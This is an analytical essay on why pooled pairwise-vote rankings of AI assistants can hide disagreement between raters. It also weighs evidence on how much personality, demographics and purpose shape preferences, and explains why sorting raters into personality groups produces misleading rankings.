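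Aiyer and Shao studied how to recover the average value that raters place on each assistant from their votes, assuming that each rater follows their own Bradley-Terry model. One vote per rater is not enough, even with an unlimited number of raters, but several votes by the same rater on the same task and pair are. Each time the smallest difference in average value between two assistants shrinks by a factor of ten, the best method needs only a fixed number of extra votes per rater. These results depend on the assumption that raters choose more consistently when they feel more strongly, which may not hold if someone reliably notices a trivial difference and chooses the same way every time.

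Gölz and colleagues calculated how far the top-ranked assistant can fall short of the one with the highest average value to raters. In their model, each rater gets some value between 0 and 1 from each assistant, and a parameter β describes how reliably votes follow value. At β = 1, a rater picks a perfect assistant over a worthless one 73% of the time, and the top-ranked assistant provides at least 85% of the best one's average value. At β = 4, where the rater picks the perfect assistant 98% of the time, that minimum drops to 23%. These are worst cases for carefully constructed populations, and they assume that the organiser draws the two assistants in a pair independently.

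Replacing the Bradley-Terry model would solve only part of this problem. Gölz and colleagues also proved that when each rater votes once and there are many assistants, no method can guarantee more than a certain share of the best average value, which is 48% at β = 4.

### The argument against a single score

The case against ranking assistants by one number has four premises:

1. Some raters consistently prefer A, and others consistently prefer B.
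2. Populations with very different preferences can produce the same pooled scores.
3. When groups disagree, the order of the assistants can depend on how much each group counts.
4. People use the scores to choose an assistant for a particular person or group.

It follows that the scores are not enough for that purpose, unless there is separate evidence that the disagreement is small.

The first premise is empirical, and the word "consistently" matters because noise alone would make votes disagree. The evidence that agreeableness and openness produce consistent differences in preference is weak. But the argument applies to any characteristic that divides raters, such as their language, for which Khalaf and colleagues did find reversals between groups.

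The second premise is a mathematical fact, which Haghtalab and colleagues illustrate with two invented populations of raters who rank six assistants, a to f. In the first population, 60% of raters rank them in alphabetical order and 40% in reverse. The second consists of ten equal groups, each with a different ranking. In both populations, the assistant that comes earlier in the alphabet wins 60% of the votes in every pair. The Bradley-Terry model therefore gives the assistants the same scores in both populations and ranks them alphabetically.

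Suppose that a user tries only the top three. In the second population, every rater would find their favourite, because it is a, b or c. In the first, 40% of raters would try the three assistants they like least and never reach their favourite, f. More data of the same kind would not help tell the two populations apart, since they give the same results for every pair. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of preference learning, reports a similar result.

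The survey (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot identify hidden types of rater, and that identifying them requires rankings of three or more answers.

The third premise follows from the flip formula, but it applies only when one group prefers A more than 50% of the time and the other less than 50%. If both groups prefer A to different degrees, no change of weights can put B ahead. Whether the third premise matters for a given pair of assistants therefore depends on the first premise and on how close the two assistants are.

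The fourth premise is true of only some readers. Hays and colleagues note that consumers, investors and technology companies treat these rankings as credible signals of quality. A consumer wants to know which assistant will suit them. An investor may care mostly about how many people prefer a company's model to its rivals, and the average over users is close to the right measure of that.

As long as all pairs count equally, the fitted scores rank assistants by average win rate, which is meaningful even when raters are divided. Haghtalab and colleagues argue that when raters differ fundamentally, the scores need not reflect what people want in any meaningful way. That is too strong a criticism of the ranking, but it is fairer to the usual interpretation of the scores, in which every assistant has one true quality and raters differ only by chance. In the three-assistant example, B should win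 63% of the time under that interpretation in a match-up that it actually loses.

### What a pooled score does well

Even when raters disagree, a pooled win rate of 56% means that a rater drawn at random from the population has a 56% chance of voting for A. To estimate that figure, researchers need a clearly defined population and a representative sample. If the sample is unbalanced, they can correct the weights as long as they know which group each rater belongs to. In the first example, a panel with 70% of its raters from the group that prefers A would give A a win rate of 62%. Weighting that group down to its true share of 60% brings the figure back to 56%.

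Averages also suit a decision that has to be the same for everyone, such as which assistant a school should license for all its pupils. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives a minimal example with two equal groups and two answers. Each group has a different favourite, which it values at 1, and it values the other answer at 0. Either answer has an average value of one half if everyone gets it, so the tie in the pooled score is correct. Giving each group its own favourite raises the average to 1.

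The same comparison works for the 60/40 population. If everyone must have the same assistant, A is the better choice by votes, 56% to 44%. If each group can have the assistant it prefers, those assistants would win 80% of the votes. The pooled score identifies the better common choice, but it does not show that separate choices would add 24 percentage points.

Even the odd result with three assistants is defensible. A is the majority's favourite, but 45% of raters put it last, while everyone puts B first or second. A school that wanted to avoid leaving many pupils with an assistant they dislike could reasonably prefer B. Other ways of combining votes would choose A. Choosing between these methods depends on what makes a good common choice, which voting data can't settle.

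Personality may also be a fairly harmless source of disagreement about two assistants. Suppose, as before, that A's lead with a given rater is d + b × z, where z is the rater's trait score in standard deviations from the average. If the trait follows a bell curve, every rater at +z has a counterpart at −z, and the trait shifts their leads by equal and opposite amounts. If d is positive and a larger lead always means a higher chance of a vote, A wins more than half of each pair's votes on average. The pooled vote then has the same winner as the average lead, however large b is. The Pell Grant example depends on lopsided preferences, with many users who care a little and a few who care a lot, which a symmetrical trait with a steady effect does not produce.

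Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a related result for any number of alternatives. The Bradley-Terry order matches the order of average value if raters' deviations from the average are independent from one alternative to the next and equally spread for all of them. The spread would be unequal if raters mostly agreed about a plain assistant but were sharply divided about a playful one. They also proved that in some populations the fitted ranking gets the order wrong even though, in every pair, most raters prefer the assistant with the higher average value.

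Pooling does the least harm when groups prefer the same option by different margins. Suppose one group chooses A 80% of the time and an equally large group chooses it 60% of the time. A's pooled win rate is 70%, a lead of 147 Elo points, while its leads within the two groups are 241 and 70 points. The pooled lead matches neither group's, but both groups, and any mixture of them, would still prefer A.

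## How much of the disagreement personality explains

How much a trait matters to a pooled score depends on how far it moves votes and on how large a lead it has to overcome. Suppose assistant A wins 56% of the votes against assistant B among raters with an average score on some trait. The log-odds, meaning the natural logarithm of the odds, are then ln(0.56/0.44) = 0.24. Differences in Bradley-Terry strength use the same unit. Now let each standard deviation of the trait shift the log-odds by b. For a rater z standard deviations above the average:

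log-odds of choosing A = 0.24 + b × z

If b is 0.1, the log-odds reach zero 2.4 standard deviations below the average. Fewer than 1% of people score below that, so almost everyone prefers A. If b is 0.5, the log-odds reach zero 0.48 standard deviations below the average, and about 32% of people prefer B.

| Shift per standard deviation (b) | Raters who prefer B | A's win rate among raters one standard deviation below average | Variance in single votes that the trait explains |
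|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | under 1% | 53% | 0.2% |
| 0.2 | 12% | 51% | 1% |
| 0.3 | 21% | 49% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 32% | 44% | 5.5% |

The calculation assumes that the trait follows a bell curve and that every standard deviation shifts the log-odds by the same amount. The shares would be different if the trait mattered only among the most disagreeable people. They also depend on A's lead. If A won 70% of the votes instead of 56%, a b of 0.5 would leave only about 5% of raters preferring B.

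The last column shows that a trait can reverse the preferences of many raters and still explain very little of the disagreement. With b at 0.5, two raters picked at random would vote differently 49% of the time, and two raters with identical trait scores would still vote differently 47% of the time. Most raters who prefer B prefer it only slightly, and any single vote is mostly chance.

### What size of effect is plausible

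Nobody seems to have measured b for agreeableness or openness by having many raters vote repeatedly on two real assistants, so we have to infer its size from other results. The largest effects come from the smallest studies. In the student experiment by Yunusov and colleagues, Rationals favoured GPT-4 and Idealists favoured Claude, both by more than half a point, but each average came from four students. Among the 29 people who had a preference between two hospital robots, an extra point of openness shifted the log-odds by about 1, but the result was not statistically significant.

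The much larger sycophancy experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that personality explains less of the disagreement. They could have missed an interaction between personality and flattery about half the size of flattery's average effect, but even that would reverse the preference only for the few people who score about two trait points from the average.

The PRISM dataset gives an indirect limit on how much of the disagreement personality explains. In late 2023, its participants wrote their own prompts, read answers from up to four models and rated each answer from 1 to 100. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed 29,347 of the rated answers, from 1,396 people. They compared only answers to the same prompt, which removes differences in how high each person tends to rate. Of the twelve text features they measured, length had the strongest association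 with ratings, at 5.6 points per standard deviation.

They then estimated how much the weight on each feature varies from person to person. On a scale that adjusts for how widely people spread their ratings, the average weight on length was 0.23, and stable differences between people had a standard deviation of 0.17. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people consistently prefer the shorter answer, other things being equal. Stable differences were largest for length and were clear for only five of the twelve features. A second method, which makes fewer assumptions, was too imprecise to confirm the result for length.

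Chen and colleagues had no personality scores, but the amount of variation in raters' tastes limits how much a trait can explain. Suppose a trait had a correlation of 0.3 with the taste for length. A rater one standard deviation higher on the trait would give length 0.3 × 0.17 = 0.05 more weight, and the preference for longer answers would disappear only at 4.5 standard deviations below the average on the trait. If unexplained variation in ratings is counted as noise, that extra weight converts roughly to a b of about 0.06 for two answers whose lengths differ by one standard deviation.

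Real assistants differ in several ways at once, and personality may affect tastes that these features miss, such as a liking for humour. So b could well be higher than 0.06, but for most pairs of assistants a value between 0 and 0.2 seems more likely than 0.5. With A at 56%, that means between almost no raters and about 12% prefer B. The range is a judgement from indirect evidence and could be too low for assistants with very different personalities.

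### Personal taste and chance

Stable tastes help little in predicting votes. Chen and colleagues found that a model that ignored individual differences put two answers to the same prompt in the right order 65.8% of the time. Of the many kinds of personal information they tried adding, the most helpful was people's written comments on other conversations, such as requests for shorter answers, which raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points. Adding demographic information together with experience of language models lowered accuracy by 0.55 points. Using a better model of everyone's shared taste raised it by 1.11 points.

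Individual differences may still matter. Participants had a median of only six conversations, too few to measure anyone's taste reliably. When Chen and colleagues estimated each person's weights separately from each half of their conversations, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of 0.02. In their simulations, real differences of the size they had found produced correlations about this low. A good personality questionnaire measures a trait far more reliably than six conversations measure a taste, so it might predict votes better than a short rating history, but only if the trait and the taste are related.

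In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much tailoring a model to individual taste helps. They trained one version of a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the combined preferences of all PRISM participants, and a personal version with additional parameters for each participant. Two years after the original study, 530 participants returned and talked to both versions, the original Llama model, and one that had been given a description of them, without knowing which was which.

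On a 100-point scale, participants rated the version with pooled training 4.3 points above the original model, and the personal version 5.8 points above it. About three quarters of the improvement therefore needed no information about the individual. When participants chose their favourite from the first responses, the personal version's advantage over the pooled one was 0.113 in log-odds, equivalent to a win rate of about 53%. This advantage narrowly missed significance after correction (p = 0.054). Another way of training on personal data might do better, so these figures do not set an upper limit on how much tastes differ.

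Preferences are hard to predict from personality partly because they vary by chance, even within the same rater. Participants ranked their highest-rated model first only 69% of the time, even though they gave both judgements after the same conversations. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people judge the same pairs of answers again after three days. Their slight preferences were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on the strong ones.

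### Splitting the variance in ratings

Claims that most of the variation in ratings comes from the raters need careful reading, because much of that variation is in how high or low each person tends to score. In *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (2026), stable differences between people accounted for 54% to 82% of the variance in most ratings of AI-written messages, and 23% for perceived empathy. Those figures don't separate generosity from everything else that stays constant in a person's ratings. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) found that differences between strict and lenient raters outweighed differences in the quality of the dialogues. The 4.5% of variance that Papangelis and colleagues attributed to two traits is also variance in scores, not in choices between assistants.

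A finer split requires every rater to score every system's answer to every prompt. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) had such a design, with three people rating emojis that language models had produced for sentences. This is how the random variation in scores divided:

| Source of variation | Share | Effect on a comparison of two systems |
|---|---|---|
| Rater | 29.1% | Cancels |
| Rater and sentence together | 22.9% | Cancels |
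| Sentence | 7.3% | Cancels |
| Residual noise | 32.6% | Remains |

The second row covers raters who score all the answers to a particular sentence unusually high or low. Like rating level, this effect cancels out when the same people rate both systems on the same sentences. The four parts add up to about 92%, which leaves at most 8% for everything else, apparently including a rater's liking for a particular system. The systems were nearly equal, accounting for 0.7% of the total variation in a related calculation that included them.

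Because the systems were so close, small differences between raters were enough to change the ranking. Leaving out one of the three raters put Claude 3 Haiku first, and leaving out another put it last. The researchers summarised the reliability of the systems' averages with this formula, where V is the variance from each source:

G = V(system)/(V(system) + V(system × rater)/raters + V(system × sentence)/sentences + V(rest)/(raters × sentences))

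G is 1 when the averages reflect only real differences between systems, and here it was 0.336. Adding sentences reduces the last two terms but not the second, which contains raters' different tastes in systems and shrinks only with more raters. If all the error came from raters, G would reach 0.8 with about 24 raters. Three raters are also too few to show how much tastes vary in a population, let alone whether personality explains the variation.

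PRISM has far more raters, but it can't provide the same split for ordinary assistants. Its participants wrote their own prompts, and according to *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), more than one person rated the same answer to the same prompt in only a few dozen cases. When two people rate different answers to different questions, it is hard to separate the effect of their tastes from the effect of what they asked.

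### Age, ethnicity and politics

Age seems to affect preferences more than ethnicity or politics does. The largest comparison is HUMAINE, in which Petrova and colleagues ranked 28 models using votes from 23,404 people in the US and the UK. Participants chose a topic, sent the same messages to two anonymous models and picked the better one or declared a tie.

A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political groups. Two unrelated rankings of 28 models would differ by an average of 9.3 places, so even the age groups agreed far more than chance would predict.

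Some models moved much further in the rankings than the average. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among British people aged 55 and over. That gap reflects both age and country, since older Americans ranked the model fifth. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was still the clear overall winner, with a 95.6% probability of being the best model, and it also came first among older people in both countries.

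Shifts in rank are a poor measure of how strongly people prefer one model to another. Many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate, so a small change in votes could move one of them several places. Still, chance alone is unlikely to explain why age had the largest effect. The study used three age groups per country, no more than it used for ethnicity or politics, so the age rankings should not have been noisier than the others.

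Petrova and colleagues did not measure personality, so their results neither show nor rule out an effect of it. Age may also be a proxy for something else, such as experience with chatbots or the topics people chose to discuss. Petrova and colleagues work for Prolific, which supplied the study's participants. Prolific sells researchers access to participants, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that evaluations need carefully chosen raters.

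The ranking also changed with the criterion people were asked to judge. Magistral Medium came second for how smoothly it handled the conversation but twelfth for trust, ethics and safety. The twelfth place is less meaningful than it looks, because 65% of votes on trust were ties. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on every criterion.

### Values and demographics as predictors

Studies of how people label texts have compared more kinds of predictor, and demographics have often been poor predictors. Deng and colleagues' 2023 analysis of eight datasets found that age, gender, location, income, political leaning and education explained only a limited part of the differences between raters, according to *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025).

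How well demographics predict ratings depends on what people are rating. In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025), demographics, especially age, strongly predicted how toxic people found a comment but only weakly predicted how safe they found a chatbot's reply. The safety data averaged 123 ratings per item, so the weak result is not simply due to a lack of raters. The researchers suggest that harm is more complex to judge than toxicity.

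Values may predict some judgements better. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement between raters, cites a study in which moral values influenced judgements of offensiveness more than geographic or cultural background did. On agreeableness, the survey mentions only a link with leniency. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) tested descriptions of people's values against demographic groups as predictors of individual answers. Grouping people by a single demographic attribute brought no significant improvement except on a set of opinion questions, where politics and religion helped. Values and demographics together worked at least as well as either alone.

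Personality predicts emotional reactions to some extent. *Persona-E²* (2026) sorted readers of news, social media posts and accounts of life experiences into six groups by personality. In every version of the analysis, two people from the same group agreed on a text's main emotional effect more often than two people from different groups. But people who react differently to sad news may still prefer the same assistant. Nobody seems to have published a fair comparison, which would measure the Big Five, values and demographics in the same raters and test how well each predicts their votes on assistants.

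### The rater's expertise and purpose

Expertise may matter more than either personality or demographics. *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2023) compared how chatbot developers, students and crowdworkers evaluated the same four chatbots. On a scale from 1 to 5, students and crowdworkers saw similar gaps between the chatbots, rarely differing by more than 0.2 standard deviations. Developers saw larger gaps, so they often differed from the other groups by more than 0.4 standard deviations, particularly in pairwise votes. However, there were only three developers, so these differences could reflect their individual tastes rather than their shared expertise.

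Raters also want assistants for different purposes. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) studied informal testing, in which people try models on their own tasks and judge the answers by their own standards. Of the 51 mostly technical users they surveyed, 82% had done this. To imitate this, the researchers had a language model rewrite standard coding problems for imaginary users, such as a beginner or an advanced developer. AI judges then chose between two models' answers from each imaginary user's point of view.

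With the original problems, GPT-5.1 beat GPT-4o in 9% of comparisons judged for the beginner and 88% of those judged for the advanced developer. Rewriting the problems for the beginner raised its win rate with that user to 94%, while a neutral rewording gave 8%. So both the standard of judgement and the wording of the request could reverse which model won. But the judges were AI models acting on a short description, and real beginners might not choose as they did.

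Itzhak and colleagues also asked six graduate students to make some of these judgements. Pairs of students agreed 94% of the time on ordinary prompts and only 40% on personalised ones. Tailoring a request to somebody may increase disagreement less than this gap suggests, because the students were judging for an assigned user rather than for themselves, and some skimmed the personalised answers because they were long.

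The sample also had only eight personalised items. All six students judged two shared items, and the published counts imply that one of these supplied 15 of the 24 pairs of judgements on personalised prompts. If the students had split three to three on that item, agreement on it would have been 40%. Itzhak and colleagues call the result inconclusive.

The PRISM conversations give better evidence that the request matters, because people were judging answers to their own questions. Chen and colleagues found that an extra standard deviation of answer length was worth 1.7 more rating points in conversations about controversial topics than in other conversations. The value of extra length also rose by 1.4 points for each standard deviation of prompt length. For most features, the weight varied at least as much between one person's conversations as between people, though some of the variation within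 a person may reflect mood rather than the request.

What people value in an answer can change without changing which model they prefer. Kirk and colleagues had participants discuss a topic of their choice, their values, something controversial and their emotional wellbeing. The trained models' advantage over the original did not differ significantly between the four subjects.

Purpose and personality could also be confused. Someone who habitually writes long, detailed prompts may seem to have a personal taste for long answers when the prompts call for them. Chen and colleagues checked this by letting the weight on answer length depend on the prompt's topic and length. The stable differences between people hardly changed, so prompting habits do not explain them.

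## Where sorting raters into personality groups breaks down

A company that worries about what a pooled score hides could give its raters a personality test, divide them into groups such as "agreeable" and "disagreeable", and publish a separate ranking for each group. These rankings could mislead even if personality strongly affected preferences, because the sorting introduces errors.

### Drawing a line through a continuous trait

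Agreeableness and openness vary by degree, so any line between high and low scorers separates people who are almost alike. The commonly used median split puts the higher-scoring half of a sample in one group and the rest in the other. If scores follow a bell curve, about 20% of people are within a quarter of a standard deviation of the line. Someone just above the line is grouped with people who score two standard deviations higher, but not with someone just below it who has nearly the same score.

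A small change in the cutoff score between two groups can move many people from one to the other. *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* scored 210 people's traits in half-point steps and turned the scores into labels. The 35 people who scored 3.5 were "barely agreeable", and the 40 who scored 4 were "slightly agreeable". If a company sorted these people into only two groups, raising the minimum score for "agreeable" from 3.5 to 4 would move one person in six.

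A cut-off that suits one sample may not suit another. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2025) assigned yes-or-no personality labels to a collection of Reddit posts, using a cut-off taken from a collection of Facebook updates and converted to the Reddit scale. The cut-off put 54% of the Facebook users in the agreeable class but 19% of the Reddit texts. The difference was partly intentional, because the researchers wanted the Reddit class to contain only strong cases. On Facebook, though, the cut-off was at the peak of the distribution, and many people without the "agreeable" label were mildly agreeable.

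Di Cursi and colleagues also describe a 2023 study in which Ji and colleagues used median splits to test whether GPT-3.5 could infer personality from text. On one collection of essays, the predictions were right only 50% to 60% of the time. Under a median split, placing someone slightly above the median instead of slightly below counts as just as big an error as confusing the two extremes.

Splitting at the median also makes real effects harder to detect. If a trait correlates with a preference at 0.20, a "high" or "low" label for that trait correlates with it at about 0.16. A study then needs about 306 raters instead of 194 to have the same chance of a significant result.

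### Are there natural personality types?

Sorting would do less harm if people formed natural types with few people in between. In 2018, Gerlach and colleagues reported that they had found four such types. According to *On "New" Personality Types* (Ones and Wiernik, 2019), they modelled the Big Five scores of more than 1.5 million people, from four datasets, as a mixture of overlapping bell curves. The usual criteria suggested 13 clusters, but the researchers kept only the four that were denser than in randomised data. Two of these appeared in all four datasets and the other two in only three.

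The clusters are close together, with each centre within one standard deviation of the population average on every trait. Mean agreeableness is 0.62 standard deviations above the population average in the "role model" cluster and 0.56 below it in the "self-centred" cluster. If we assume that agreeableness has a standard deviation of 0.8 within each cluster, a randomly chosen "self-centred" person would be more agreeable than a randomly chosen "role model" about 15% of the time.

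The clusters may not be real. In their commentary *A robust data-driven approach identifies four personality types*, Katahira, Kunisato and colleagues (2020) generated artificial scores on two traits from a lopsided distribution with one peak and no clusters. Matching a lopsided shape takes several symmetrical bell curves, and the best fit used seven. Gerlach and colleagues' procedure then classified three of the seven as meaningful clusters, although only 45.5% of the artificial people belonged to any of them. Similarly, when Freudenstein and colleagues reanalysed one of the real datasets, they found that only 42% of people belonged to one of the four types.

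Real trait scores are lopsided too, but Katahira and colleagues did not measure how much this affected the original result. In *Reply to: Four personality types may be neither robust nor exhaustive* (2019), Gerlach and colleagues stand by their findings but share the concern about using the types prematurely in personality assessment. Freudenstein and colleagues urge practitioners to keep measuring traits as continuous dimensions, according to Ulm University's *New "Matters Arising" in Nature Human Behaviour*.

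Other researchers have found different numbers of types. *Personality types revisited* lists large studies that favour three, four or five. In one of them, Specht and colleagues found that three types fit a German sample and four fit an Australian one.

The broadest evidence is *Dimensions over categories*, a meta-analysis by Haslam, McGrath and colleagues. It covers 317 findings on whether people vary continuously or fall into separate categories on particular psychological differences, including personality traits and mental disorders. Each finding came from comparing patterns in real data with two simulated datasets, one continuous and one with separate categories. The real data clearly looked more like the continuous simulation in 76% of the findings and more like the categorical one in 17%. The rest were ambiguous.

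Normal personality was one area where the evidence consistently favoured continuous traits. Older studies that lacked the simulated comparison found categories 58% of the time, but Haslam and colleagues suspect that many of those results are false and conclude that categories are "perhaps mythical" in personality. If so, a questionnaire that assigns types, such as the Keirsey test in the experiment with GPT-4 and Claude, only divides a continuous population into more groups.

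### How many raters end up in the wrong group

A test score is also an imperfect guide to the trait itself. Suppose that measured scores have a correlation of r with the true trait and that both follow bell curves. The share of people whom a median split puts in the correct half is then:

share correct = ½ + arcsin(r)/π

The formula follows from geometry. The true trait and the measured score can be drawn as two directions in a plane, at an angle whose cosine is r. Each person is a point, equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. For each of the two directions, a line through the centre at right angles to it separates people with high values from people with low values. These two lines cross at the same angle as the directions, and the people in the two wedges with that angle are put in the wrong group. When r is 0.5, the angle is 60 degrees, so the wedges cover 120 of the 360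 degrees and a third of people end up in the wrong group.

Putting raters in the wrong group makes the groups look more alike. Suppose that assistant A wins 80% of votes among highly agreeable raters and 20% among the rest. If a third of each measured group belongs in the other, A wins ⅔ × 80% + ⅓ × 20% = 60% of votes in the first measured group and 40% in the second, which shrinks the gap from 60 percentage points to 20.

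That calculation assumes that preference changes abruptly at the median. If it changes steadily with the trait, the errors reduce the gap less, because most of the misplaced raters are near the middle and have weak preferences. The gap is then multiplied by r, and the measured win rates are 65% and 35%.

When the difference between groups is smaller, misplacing raters can hide the fact that the groups prefer different options. In the earlier example, raters high in openness chose A 55% of the time and all others chose it 48% of the time. If the two groups were equal in size and a third of the raters in each were misplaced, A would win about 53% of votes in one group and just over 50% in the other. Both groups would then seem to prefer A.

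Researchers who know the error rate can correct for it. If a third of raters are misplaced, they would multiply the observed gap by three. But this also triples the margin of error, so they would need nine times as many independent votes for the same precision.

If measurement error is random, a score's correlation with the true trait is the square root of its reliability. A two-item agreeableness score with a reliability of 0.41 therefore correlates 0.64 with true agreeableness, and splitting raters at the median puts 72% of them in the correct half. A nine-item score with a reliability of 0.76 has a correlation of 0.87 and puts 84% in the correct half.

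Ten-item tests are still in use. In *"Cute Companion" or "Awful Thing"*, Macdonald, Fiani and colleagues (2026) gave one to 163 people who judged videos of five robots. None of the five traits correlated significantly with how people saw the robots. With this sample size, a correlation must reach about 0.15 to be significant. If this test measures traits no better than the two agreeableness items above, the true correlation would have to be about 0.24 to produce an observed one of 0.15, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

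### Inferring personality from conversation

A company with millions of stored conversations might prefer to infer its users' personalities without asking them questions. How well this works depends on the conversation. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024) had 566 people each send 15 messages to a GPT-4 chatbot. GPT-4 then estimated their Big Five scores from the transcripts, and the researchers compared these estimates with scores from a 60-item questionnaire.

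When the chatbot was told to find out about the user's personality, the average correlation with the questionnaire was 0.44. It fell to 0.22 when the chatbot was only getting to know the user, and to 0.12 when it acted as an ordinary helpful assistant. The last figure is the most relevant to a company's existing records, because people in them mostly ask for help with tasks.

Targeted questions also produced moderate correlations in a smaller study, *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* by Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026). They had 33 people hold 20 short conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash, each on an open question, such as one about the last time someone asked them for a favour. A language model scored the transcripts, and participants then filled in a 50-item questionnaire. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.38 for agreeableness, 0.46 for openness and 0.58 for extraversion. With so few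 people, the true correlation for agreeableness could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.64.

The table applies the formula to these results and to the questionnaires. For the conversations, "correct" means only that the person is in the same half as on the questionnaire.

| Source of the trait score | r | Correct half | True win rates of 80% and 20% appear as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine questionnaire items, agreeableness | 0.87 | 84% | 70% and 30% |
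| Two questionnaire items, agreeableness | 0.64 | 72% | 63% and 37% |
| Guided conversations, openness | 0.46 | 65% | 59% and 41% |
| Guided conversations, agreeableness | 0.38 | 62% | 57% and 43% |
| Ordinary use of an assistant, average of five traits | 0.12 | 54% | 52% and 48% |

Tossing a coin would put 50% of people in the correct half, so ordinary conversations are hardly any better.

The comparison slightly understates the accuracy of the conversations, because the questionnaire contains errors too. If its agreeableness scale had a reliability of 0.8 and the two methods made unrelated errors, a correlation of 0.38 with the questionnaire would imply a correlation of about 0.42 with the true trait. The share of people placed in the correct half would rise only from 62% to 64%. But the errors may well be related, because someone who thinks they are kinder than they are will probably give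 the same impression in a conversation, and both methods will then make the same mistake. As Matšenas and colleagues point out, nobody can observe true personality directly, so checking one self-description against another is partly circular.

People's descriptions of their own personalities can differ greatly from their partners' descriptions of them. In *Can ChatGPT Read Who You Are?* (2023), 155 Czech participants rated their own personalities, and their partners rated them too. The researchers sorted the scores into low, neutral and high. At least half of the people who rated themselves low in neuroticism had partners who rated them neutral or high. A company would therefore get different groups depending on whom it asked, though this doesn't show whose ratings were right.

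Language models can also score people's traits too high or too low overall. In the study by Peters and colleagues, GPT-4 tended to underestimate participants' traits. When Di Cursi and colleagues gave five models detailed descriptions of each trait, the models said too often that the trait was present. A median split would cancel a shift that was the same for everyone, but with a fixed cut-off, the shift would put some people from one group into the other.

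### Thirty-two groups of raters

Using all five traits makes the groups more specific but much smaller. Splitting each trait in two gives 32 groups. If the traits were unrelated and each split fell at the median, 1,000 raters would form groups of about 31. With one vote per rater, the win rate in a group that size has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

Small groups also produce false reversals. If A's true win rate were 55% in all 32 groups, B would still come out ahead in about nine of them by chance. Confirming a 55% win rate takes nearly 800 votes, as calculated earlier, so 32 groups would need about 25,000 raters.

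In practice, the groups would also differ in size. Ones and Wiernik note that highly conscientious people are more often agreeable than disagreeable. In *Vibe Check*, participants' extraversion, agreeableness and openness were positively correlated. Suppose every pair of traits had a correlation of 0.3, with emotional stability in place of neuroticism. Among 1,000 raters, about 105 would then be above the median on all five traits and another 105 below it on all five. The 20 smallest groups would have about 22 members each.

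Some groups become nearly empty when the cut-off is a fixed point on the scale and most people are on one side of it. Suppose 90% of raters are above the midpoint for openness, 90% for agreeableness, 80% for conscientiousness, 70% for emotional stability and 50% for extraversion. These shares are invented, and the calculation again treats the traits as unrelated. The two largest groups would contain 454 of the 1,000 raters. Sixteen of the 32 groups would have fewer than ten members each, and about 46 in total. The rarest combination would have an expected 0.3 members.

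Sorting people by even one trait can leave a group almost empty. In *Can ChatGPT Read Who You Are?*, each participant wrote four texts. Of the 620 texts, 316 came from people high in openness and only eight from people low in it, so the low group had two people.

Sorting raters by more traits also puts more of them in the wrong group. If a ten-item test places 72% of people in the correct half of each trait, and the errors are independent, it would place only 0.72⁵ = 19% of raters in the correct one of the 32 groups formed by five traits. Even at 84% per trait, more than half of raters would be in the wrong group.

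### Disagreement inside a group

Even a perfect personality test would put people with different tastes in the same group. Suppose that raters are evenly split between A and B, and that openness has a correlation of 0.3 with how strongly a rater leans towards A, which would be high for a personality trait. The formula for sorting errors applies here too, because it gives the probability that a person is on the same side of the median for two related quantities. With r at 0.3, that probability is 60%, so 40% of the raters in the more open half would still prefer B.

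In the more open half, 60% of raters prefer A and 40% prefer B. If a company gave everyone in that half A, it would suit 60% of them, compared with 50% if it ignored personality. The split would remove only about 6% of the variance in raters' preferences, and the rest would remain within the two groups. In the experiment with mirrored chatbots, no trait predicted who would feel closer to their opposite.

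People can also get the same trait score in different ways. On the TIPI, someone who gives the maximum of 7 to both "sympathetic, warm" and "critical, quarrelsome" gets 4 for agreeableness, because the test reverses the second answer. So does someone who answers 4 to both. The first person might want an assistant that is affectionate but argues back, and the second might not care much either way.

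*If Gordon Allport was right* takes this objection further. Allport, a psychologist, held that the traits researchers extract from many people's answers describe an abstract average person, not any individual. Someone who rejects this view can still doubt a group average, because a trait can be real and yet have little to do with which assistant a particular person prefers.

### When equal scores don't mean equal traits

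Personality groups that span several countries require a questionnaire that works the same way in each one. Laajaj, Macours and colleagues (2019), in *Challenges to capture the big five personality traits in non-WEIRD populations*, examined 29 surveys of 94,751 people in 23 low- and middle-income countries. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) Most of the surveys were face-to-face interviews. The researchers checked whether answers to questions about the same trait were correlated, as they are in the United States.

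The researchers could compare the same 15 questions in 23 of the surveys, and in only two did every question group with the trait it was supposed to measure. Answers to the agreeableness questions were the least consistent. The same 15 questions worked much better in an online test that 198,356 people from some of the same countries had taken voluntarily. In that test, all 15 questions grouped correctly in 10 of 14 countries, which suggests that culture is not the main problem.

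The interview itself seems to be part of the problem. When Laajaj and colleagues assigned interviewers to people at random, the choice of interviewer explained 9% of the variation in trait scores in Kenya and 3% in Colombia. People also tended to agree with whatever the interviewer read out. Correcting for this habit reduced the number of cases in which a question correlated negatively with others about the same trait from 17 to one. Restricting the main surveys to people with some college education brought no improvement, so education did not explain the poor results on its own.

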